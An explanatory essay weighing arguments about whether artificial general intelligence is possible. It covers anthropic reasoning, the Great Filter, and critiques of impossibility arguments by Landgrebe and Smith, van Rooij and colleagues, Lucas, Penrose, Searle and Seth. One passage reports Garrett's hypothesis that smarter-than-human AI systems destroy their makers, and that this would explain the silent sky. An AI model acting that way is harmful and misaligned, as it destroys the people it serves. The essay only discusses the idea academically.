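The rare scenario requires an enormous universe. Even if every atom in the observable universe were a planet with life, at odds of 1 in 10^1000 intelligence would almost certainly not evolve on any of them. But the universe may extend far beyond what we can observe, perhaps infinitely, in which case intelligence would evolve somewhere.

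We would find intelligence on our planet however hard it was to evolve. The same isn't true of sonar, which bats and dolphins have but people could have evolved without. Shulman explains in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that we would not expect to find sonar here if it were very hard to evolve, so finding it is good evidence that it isn't.

Human-level intelligence is physically possible in both scenarios, because human brains exist. The scenarios differ in how much evolution's success should encourage engineers. If evolution produced intelligence on only one of 10^1000 planets, that success gives engineers hardly any reason to expect that they can produce it too.

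### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and the debate centres on two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

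Shulman and Bostrom use an example called God's Coin Toss to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Suppose you are one of these people and know the set-up, and your room turns out to be among the first ten. What probability should you give to heads?

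Under SSA, you were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails. Your discovery is therefore a hundred times as likely under heads, and since the coin was fair, the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

Under SIA, you should favour tails by 100 to 1 before you see your door number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by 100 to 1, so the odds become even. You can reach the same answer by noticing that the first ten rooms hold exactly ten people however the coin lands.

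SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If you count yourself only among people who have discovered they are in the first ten rooms, SSA gives even odds too. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class.

SSA doesn't favour either scenario when applied to evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare. The fact that we evolved should then not, by itself, change how likely we think each scenario is.

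SIA overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, which would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as hard evolution would. Even if other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who followed SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. SIA favours very easy evolution less than moderately easy evolution, because if evolution were very easy, intelligence would usually appear early, and few observers would be on a planet that, like ours, took 4.5 billion years to produce it.

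SIA is hard to trust because it settles a question in biology almost without looking at any biology. It also implies that anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept these results, but anyone who doesn't has to examine the evolutionary record itself.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

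The selection effect guarantees that we find every innovation our own evolution required among our ancestors, but not that any of them also evolved independently in other animals. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it counts as evidence under SSA.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and the elephants' line about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. If learning and tool use had needed extraordinary luck to evolve from a worm's nervous system, we would not expect several animals to have evolved them separately.

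Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution about this evidence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never evolve into a human-level one, just as a chess program's methods can't easily be extended to other tasks. The nerve cells that all these animals share could have been the lucky accident, since nervous systems evolved only once on Earth. Less visible traits inherited from a common ancestor could also matter. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had.

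None of these animals reached the human level, so getting from intelligence like a crow's to intelligence like a person's could require an extremely improbable step. The lack of a second human-level species is weak evidence of such a step, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are already the dominant tool users.

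### Lucky steps and the age of the Earth

The date people appeared is evidence too. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. It could be far shorter or far longer. If intelligence usually evolved in far less time, we would probably have appeared early in Earth's history, and we didn't. The typical time is therefore probably far longer, so most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

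The same reasoning limits the number of lucky steps. Robin Hanson compared evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the easiest lock takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest a hundred hours. If you only hear about the attempts that succeed, the hard locks all took roughly the same time, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time. This holds even for a lock that would take a million years on average. You can therefore estimate from the times roughly how many hard locks there were, but not how hard each one was.

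For evolution, a hard step is one that would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Among planets where all n hard steps succeed, the fraction that finish by time t is

(t/T)^n

where T is the whole habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80 per cent of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With seven, about a fifth would, and with twenty, only about 1 per cent.

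So intelligence probably didn't need dozens of lucky steps, although one or two steps could still have been arbitrarily hard. Hard steps also tend to be spread out in time, so probably at most one has happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This supports the case that AGI is possible, because engineers can skip most of the early steps, such as the origin of cells.

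Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. It gets strong support under SIA and mixed, perhaps moderate, support under SSA. Their conclusion seems fair, though the support is strongest for the evolution of crow-level intelligence from simple nervous systems. For the step from there to human intelligence, the only evidence is that it happened once and quickly.

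### The silent sky

The argument from past absence also has a cosmic version:

1. If machine intelligence were feasible, some older civilisation would have built it.
2. That machine, or its makers, would have spread through space or altered it in ways we could see.
3. We see nothing of the kind.
4. So machine intelligence is not feasible.

This version of the argument draws on a far larger part of space and time than the history of computing, which partly addresses Turing's objection about small samples. It also builds on the Fermi paradox, named after Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. The laws of physics and chemistry that allowed life on Earth hold everywhere, planets are common, and the universe is very old, so we might expect signs of other civilisations, but we have found none. Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from developing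 into a lasting civilisation that spreads among the stars.

Machines make the silence more puzzling because they could travel between stars without food or air. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station generates in about half a day. At that speed, probes could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age.

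But the silence has several possible explanations. The title of a very short 2014 post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, gives two. If nearly all planets get stuck before producing a technological species, nobody is out there to build AI, and the silence provides no evidence about whether it can be built.

An early filter is quite likely on present knowledge. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, cite work by Anders Sandberg and others that puts the uncertainty about how often life begins at more than 200 orders of magnitude. Xu and Shulman say that because an early filter has a substantial probability to begin with, the lack of visible aliens can't be very strong evidence about anything that happens later. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) suggests that technological species could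 also be rare on planets with life, because so much of Earth's history passed before one appeared. The convergence of animal intelligence fits an early filter too, and *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* uses it to place the filter before the first central nervous system.

A silent sky is weaker evidence against AGI if we may have no neighbours close enough to detect. Suppose the chance of having none is 50 per cent, whether or not AGI is feasible. The chance of a silent sky is then at least 50 per cent if AGI is feasible and at most 100 per cent if it isn't, so silence can at most double the odds against AGI being feasible. A sceptic who started with a 10 per cent probability that AGI is not feasible could raise it to no more than about 18 per cent.

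The sceptic's explanation also doesn't account for the silence. Suppose AGI is impossible, but the Galaxy has produced thousands of species as clever as we are. Over millions of years, some of them could presumably have sent out ships or built something enormous without AGI. Something else must have stopped them, such as the difficulty of interstellar travel or a tendency to destroy themselves. An obstacle of that kind can explain the silence even if AGI is possible.

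The claim that we would see the effects of such machines is also doubtful. One reader of the 2014 post worked out that ten thousand radio-using civilisations spread evenly through the Galaxy would be about 900 light years apart. Stray broadcasts like Earth's would be far too faint to detect at that distance. But the reader thought astronomers could have seen structures on the scale of a star, which would glow in the infrared.

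Ivliev expects successful machines to be hard to detect, with small probes and little waste energy. He still concludes from the absence of alien artefacts near the Sun that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining automated industry in space. The harder such probes are to detect, the weaker that inference becomes. Nobody has searched the Solar System for ten-kilogram objects, so here too, the search could have missed what it was looking for. And if something does stop civilisations just before they automate industry in space, it could be war or instability rather than a technical limit on machines.

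*Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) considers the hypothesis that AI explains the silence. On this hypothesis, smarter-than-human systems destroy their makers before those makers have settled other planets, so technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years. If this is right, the sky is silent because such systems are feasible. The usual objection, which *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* takes from a remark by Hanson, is that a machine capable of replacing its makers would survive them and could spread in their place. Garrett's hypothesis therefore works only if the machines usually perish too or do not spread.

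### Grace's argument from the Great Filter

Katja Grace drew a stronger conclusion from the silence by combining it with SIA. Imagine two universes, each with a million planets that have life. In the first, only one planet produces a species like ours, which spreads through space. In the second, all million planets produce such a species, but only one spreads. Both universes contain one spreading civilisation, so both skies look almost equally empty. But the second universe, where the filter comes late, contains a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA favours it by a million to one.

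Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, concluded that we should raise our estimate of the chance of human extinction. She found that SSA supports the same conclusion for some reference classes. According to Shulman and Bostrom, she also argued that a sufficiently powerful AI should be better than its makers at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. So if nearly all civilisations at our stage fail to spread, probably few of them ever build such an AI, and we should be less confident that we can.

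How strongly a silent universe counts against AGI depends on what else could stop civilisations from building it. If most die in wars or epidemics before they can build such a machine, the argument gives little reason to think that it can't exist. The argument also concerns machines that can cross interstellar space, and an AGI that only matched an ordinary adult would be no better able to do that than we are.

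If computers can simulate conscious brains, advanced civilisations might create far more simulated people with experiences like ours than ever lived on planets. SIA then strongly favours the hypothesis that we are simulated. In that case our empty sky is part of the simulation and is poor evidence about the universe outside, where somebody has evidently built very powerful computers. Xu and Shulman use this point against the prediction of doom, without endorsing SIA. The point also weakens Grace's inference about machines, because that inference relies on SIA, which ends up supporting advanced AI.

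### Pereira's argument from the size of minds

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the fact that we are human, without relying on evidence about aliens. He reasons that if the future contains vast numbers of conscious superintelligences, a randomly chosen observer would almost certainly be one of them, and it would be a strange coincidence that we aren't.

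Other animals are a problem for this reasoning because they vastly outnumber people and many are probably conscious. A random observer should therefore be something like a fish or a mouse. To solve this, Pereira weights observers by the size of their minds. A human mind contains more experience than a mouse's, so a random sample of experience is more likely to come from a human. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

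Using that weighting, Pereira argues that we probably won't create superintelligence. If people create one, they or it will create many, and those minds would be so large that they would account for most of the conscious experience there ever is. But we should expect human minds to be fairly typical of conscious experience, so superintelligences probably won't account for most of it. Pereira adds that this also makes AGI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over ten.

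The weighting has to make humans typical, but weighting minds by their number of neurons, the most natural measure of size, doesn't do that. The world's eight billion people have about 7 × 10^20 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high estimate for insects was 10^24, more than a thousand times as many. Even if each insect has only 3,000 neurons, insects have about forty times as many as people. Counting insects as unconscious would help, and so would a measure that grows faster than the number of neurons. If a mind's weight grew with the square of that number, people would outweigh insects several hundred times over, even on the high estimate, but we would be choosing the measure because it gives the answer we want.

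Pereira admits that whether humans outweigh other animals is an open question, and suggests that something like Φ might settle it. Φ is the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Using Φ would weaken his argument, because Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, holds that an ordinary digital computer has almost no Φ, whatever program it runs. If so, a superintelligence on such a computer would have almost no weight and could exist without making us atypical. More generally, the argument applies only to conscious machines, and an AGI need not be conscious.

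Even with a suitable measure, the conclusion depends on rejecting SIA. Suppose superintelligence has an even chance of arriving, and would account for 99.9 per cent of all experience if it did. We are then a thousand times as likely to find ourselves human if it never arrives, so finding that we are human lowers the probability of its arrival from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. SIA weights the future with superintelligence a thousand times more heavily because it contains a thousand times as much experience, which brings the probability back to 50 per cent, as in God's Coin Toss.

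The reasoning also counts against any very large future, including one with trillions of ordinary people and no machines. Pereira acknowledges that he has identified no particular obstacle to superintelligence, only a reason to suspect one exists. Engineers with a plausible design would have little reason to abandon it on these grounds.

### If nobody survives to see it

A smarter-than-human system might eliminate every observer when it arrived. If so, anyone who looked back would see a past without such a system. This resembles survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a risk only by those who survived it.

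Whether a clean record is evidence that such systems are impossible also depends on how observers should be counted, which is disputed. Suppose there were a thousand civilisations at our stage. If such systems are impossible, all thousand remain, but if they are possible and have already destroyed 90 per cent of civilisations, only a hundred do. Under SSA, with the remaining observers as the reference class, everyone sees a clean record in both cases, so the record is not evidence either way. Under SIA, the record favours impossibility by ten to one, because ten times as many observers see a clean record if such systems are impossible.

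The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example supports the view that survival is evidence. If fifty marksmen fire at you and you survive, you should suspect that they meant to miss, even though you could not have observed any other outcome. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, likewise argues against the claim that survivorship biases estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record.

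A version of the survivorship point applies to the sky. If machines spread at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, the first sign of them would precede their arrival by only about a hundred years, even from the far side of the Galaxy, so nearly everyone who looked before they came would see nothing. But their speed doesn't explain why they haven't already reached us. If such machines were common, they would have taken most planets long ago, and most civilisations with an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the history of the universe than we do.

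The survivorship argument applies only to an AGI that would have left no survivors. People would have survived to notice an AGI that kept accounts and translated contracts as well as a competent person, so the argument does not weaken the evidence from its absence over the past seventy years.

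## Arguments that machines cannot do what living brains do

Seventy years without an AGI are, by themselves, only weak evidence that nobody can build one. On Davidson's preferred figures, they raise a 10 per cent probability of impossibility only to about 12 per cent. A theory that explained the failures could raise that probability much further, because it would also cover machines that nobody has tried to build. For example, the conservation of energy rules out all perpetual motion machines, including untried designs.

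A theory that explains the absence of AGI by ruling out intelligent machines must still allow for intelligent animals, so it has to rest on something that brains have and no machine could have. The conservation of energy needs no such distinction, because nothing in nature breaks it. Philosophers and scientists have looked for the difference between brains and machines in the brain's complexity, in the difficulty of learning from examples, in a theorem of mathematical logic and in the nature of living tissue.

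### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, compare AGI to perpetual motion outright. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher, and they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They think no machine will ever have even the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, their argument runs:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
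2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So an AGI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In a complex system, the parts and their interactions change over time, energy flows in from outside, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because its parts always affect one another in the same way, so equations can describe it. A conversation is hard to describe with equations because each remark changes what both speakers know and want, and so what counts as a sensible reply.

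Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who think that brains obey the laws of physics but are too complex for anyone to predict their behavior from those laws.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average close to 3.5, and so does having 6,000 people each roll a die once.

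They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After a hundred rounds, players who began with $100 should have about $13,000 on average, but a few extremely lucky people hold nearly all the money and a typical player has about 50 cents.

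Machine learning depends on past cases resembling future ones. Statistical theory can guarantee that a program that makes few errors on its training examples will also make few on new cases, but only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate for training.

Losing a guarantee of success doesn't make failure certain. A doctor who trained in the 1990s had no guarantee that her training would fit the diseases of 2020, but many such doctors coped with a new virus. Non-ergodicity doesn't prevent modelling by itself either, since a few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

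Landgrebe and Smith also have to explain why brains succeed. They write that a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one kind of physical system can do it, even though all the evolution and experience that shaped that system lie in the past. They argue that machines cannot match brains because engineers can never obtain a good enough model of a brain, not because brains break some rule that binds machines.

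### Matching an ability without modelling the brain

An obvious objection is that a computer could simulate a brain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, and a brain is presumably one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture. They add that simulating a brain this way would require the equations and exact starting state of about 10^26 particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly interacts with, which is more than anyone could measure.

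In the same reply, they say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. This is a large concession, because in their book they say they use "impossible" mainly in the mathematical sense, with the halting problem as an example. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no amount of extra information about the programs would help. A lack of measurements is a different kind of obstacle. It makes copying a brain particle by particle infeasible, but hardly anyone proposes to do that.

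Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path and could not predict an open environment. But a person has the same limits, and a simulation that coped with the unexpected as well as that person did would be an AGI.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, who worked at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He separates the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith support only the first, with a long survey of existing methods. For the second, they say that modelling such systems would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never be possible. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers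 could not have imagined calculus either. He also quotes the complex-systems textbook that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, which rejects the idea that such systems can never be understood and calls them "algorithmic".

Rapaport's more important objection is to the premise that an AGI must emulate a brain. Two systems can produce the same results by different internal methods, and an AGI only has to produce the results. Human intelligence also covers a range, since no two people think alike, and a machine only needs to fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are nowhere near that reliable. People act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, and Rapaport suspects that thinking is possible only because they ignore most of the world's detail.

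The book considers and rejects ways to build an AGI without emulating human intelligence. But its authors accept that machines already do some narrow tasks very well without copying a brain, so they need to explain why general intelligence would require copying one. They rely heavily on language, which they consider both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In their view, nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. The book came out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later, GPT-4.5 passed Turing's five-minute test, which is much more than the argument would lead anyone to expect, though it doesn't show mastery of language.

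Landgrebe and Smith now point to flaws in the tests that companies use to measure their models, such as questions that had leaked into the training data. They admit that a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. They also predict that machines will fail tests with truly new material because, they say, machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols that were missing from their training data. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the gold-medal score of OpenAI's model in 2025 counts against this prediction, although Olympiad problems can often be solved with familiar methods.

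### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, put the obstacle somewhere else. They grant that thinking may be a form of computation, which would mean that some program behaves as people do. They claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

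They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. But her program must not exceed a certain length.

Ingenia's target is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that a human might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human in that situation, a program that picks at random will choose a human one 1 per cent of the time. Ingenia has to find, with more than a negligible chance of success, a program A that does slightly better than that:

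P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is the program's advantage over chance. The advantage may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n, such as 1/n³.

According to the theorem, this task is intractable. The time required grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the resources needed for long situations would be astronomical. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is to decide, from examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable if a large family of famously hard problems has no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume.

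Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, then test the programs it produced on fresh examples. The answers would follow a short program if and only if the best of these programs beat chance. Her method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so she can't have such a method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and will be at best a "decoy". They apply the same conclusion to large parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning.

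The reduction doesn't establish this conclusion. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the examples in the story are of human behaviour, while those in the proof can follow any pattern that a fast program could generate, because Ingenia's method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, and computer scientists have known a similar result since the 1980s. It doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

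Some patterns are too hard for any learner to predict in a reasonable time, such as the yes-or-no answers of a stranger who chooses each one by feeding the question into a strong cipher with a secret key. Human behavior is more regular. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, their sentences mostly follow a grammar, and they tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used in image recognition research. But a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would make it intractable to learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

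Every learning method has inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to pictures, in which the same detail can appear in any position. A child learning to talk from the people around her also starts with biases, which come from evolution. As Guerzhoy says, nobody has proved that any biases are good enough for learning the whole range of human behaviour, though nobody has ruled them out either.

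One could try to repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any procedure with pencil and paper, including a cipher, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the written steps, the procedure may become easy to learn. If they leave out a secret key, no learner, human or machine, could predict the result, and an AGI would not have to do better than a human.

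The blog essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares the theorem to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution doesn't try proteins at random, though. According to Gyges, van Rooij and colleagues say that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. But most of those situations are nonsense that no sensible program would consider. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the proof rests on Perfect-vs-Chance and not on a count of situations. But Gyges gives a good example in phone autocorrect, which guesses the intended word far more often than a random choice from the dictionary would.

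Van Rooij and colleagues expect people to be impressed by existing systems, and say that more rigorous tests will show how far these systems are from human. They may well be right about the differences. But the theorem requires performance only barely better than chance, which a system can achieve while making many mistakes that humans wouldn't. They could answer that the situations in which today's programs succeed are too simple to count, since the theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer. But human lives are finite, and a theorem about increasing length doesn't establish how hard the task is at any particular length.

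The theorem also concerns imitating humans, which an AGI doesn't need to do. For example, a machine that never made a mistake in long division would be better at it than any human, even though it wouldn't behave like one.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas published a very different argument in 1961. It starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994.

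Given a set S of axioms and rules for arithmetic that a machine could apply, Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, G, that in effect means "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved G, G would be false, and Gödel showed that S would also contradict itself. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, it can't prove G, which makes G true.

Lucas reasoned that any computer that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules is equivalent to a formal system. Such a computer can never produce that system's Gödel sentence, but Lucas held that we can see the sentence is true. He concluded that no computer can do everything that a human mind can.

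Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but objected that nobody had proved that human minds are free of them. He thought people gave wrong answers too often to feel superior when a machine failed. And finding a question that one machine can't answer doesn't show that people surpass all machines, since another machine might answer it.

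Hilary Putnam pointed out that we can prove only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too. To go further than the machine, we would have to know that S is consistent. We might manage this for a short list of axioms, but not for a program long and complicated enough to reason like a person. Experts can be wrong even about short lists. The logician Gottlob Frege thought he had put arithmetic on secure foundations until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

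The philosopher C. H. Whiteley invented a sentence that puts Lucas in the machine's position: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't prove that their minds have a power his lacks.

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas about what his theorem implied. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim to have proved it.

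Even a sound version of the argument would not by itself rule out AGI. Very few adults consider a Gödel statement, so a machine that could not recognise that its own was true might still match them at everything they do. The argument counts against AGI only if ordinary understanding also depends on something that no program can do, as Penrose thinks it does. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses an undiscovered quantum process inside microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would collapse within about 10^-13 seconds in a warm brain, some ten billion times faster than a neuron fires. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions, but nobody has shown that such a process contributes to thinking.

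### Understanding, consciousness and living tissue

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out other shapes as the book instructs, and pushes them back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands no Chinese. A computer also only manipulates symbols by their shape, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

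Some critics answer that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside it doesn't. But an AGI could exist even if Searle is right, because he assumes that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's and denies only that the machine really understands Chinese.

Someone could argue against AGI by denying that any rulebook would produce such good replies, but Searle's story does not support that denial.

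Searle called his position biological naturalism. He held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and that simulating a brain does not produce consciousness, just as simulating a stomach does not digest a pizza. But he did not think that only living things could be conscious. As Rapaport notes, Searle wrote that our bodies and brains are machines. He allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

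The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in a 2025 paper that consciousness probably depends on features of living things, such as a body that constantly has to keep itself alive. The same program can run on many computers, but a brain has no clear line between program and hardware, because every cell's activity also changes the cell. Seth claims that a conscious computer is unlikely on the present course, but he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. He also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and thinks people wrongly assume that the two must increase together.

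A sceptic about AGI still needs the premise that some cognitive task requires consciousness. In *Introduction*, an overview of commentaries on Chalmers, Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield considers consciousness crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom".

People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When researchers press them to guess, they can often point to objects there or say which way something is moving. So the brain can do some visual work without conscious sight. But these patients rarely use the information without prompting, and they do worse than people with normal vision, which suggests that consciousness affects what people can do.

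A machine might not need consciousness to do the same work as a brain. Perhaps consciousness helps people because it makes information available to memory, speech and planning all at once. Engineers could try to build the same arrangement into a machine, whether or not the machine felt anything. Living tissue might also just use less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine that needed a power station to match it would not be very useful, but it would still be an AGI.

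### Which routes each argument would close

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI built on logical rules would fail because people don't think by following such rules. Landgrebe and Smith say he was right. He was largely right about the method most researchers were using at the time. Neural networks avoid much of his criticism because they learn from examples and don't need hand-written rules. So it matters whether an argument applies to one method, to digital computers, or to everything people could build.

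| Argument | What it would exclude, if sound | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Every AGI that people could engineer | Narrow AI |
| Lucas and Penrose | Digital computers, if ordinary tasks need the non-computable ability | A device that uses the same process as the brain |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Learning human-like behaviour from examples of it | Copying a brain's structure, or training a machine by some other method |
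| Searle | Understanding that comes from a program alone | AGI on an ordinary computer |
| Seth's view, in its strongest form | Consciousness in anything that isn't alive | AGI without consciousness |

Penrose's argument would also rule out the quantum computers that companies are now building. They can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. The device he has in mind would need new physics.

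Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out every non-biological route to artificial general intelligence only if, as they assume, engineers must emulate the brain. Without that assumption, it rules out predictive software models of brains but not machines that reach the same abilities in another way.

If only living things can be conscious, and some task that ordinary adults can do requires consciousness, then no non-biological system could have artificial general intelligence. Wisdom, which Greenfield suggests, is a reasonable place to look for such a task, but nobody has shown that an unconscious adviser must give worse advice than a wise person.

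## Whether such a system already exists and is not recognised as one

The argument from past absence assumes that no AGI has existed, but some well-informed people think one already does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so.

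He had something to sell, but he could still have been right. That depends on what he meant by AGI, which he didn't define.

### How the definition decides the answer

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in the year that AGI already existed. By AGI he meant an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars before people lose interest. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

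This definition sets a low bar, because an app can make a fortune by luck. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a stricter financial definition, under which an AI must be able to generate $100 billion in profit. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* gives the example of the iPhone, which has earned billions but is not generally intelligent.

Definitions that compare machines with people also leave the required level of ability unclear if they don't specify which people. Most adults can't translate Hungarian, so a machine needs almost no Hungarian to equal the average adult, but it needs a great deal to equal a professional translator and more to equal the best one.

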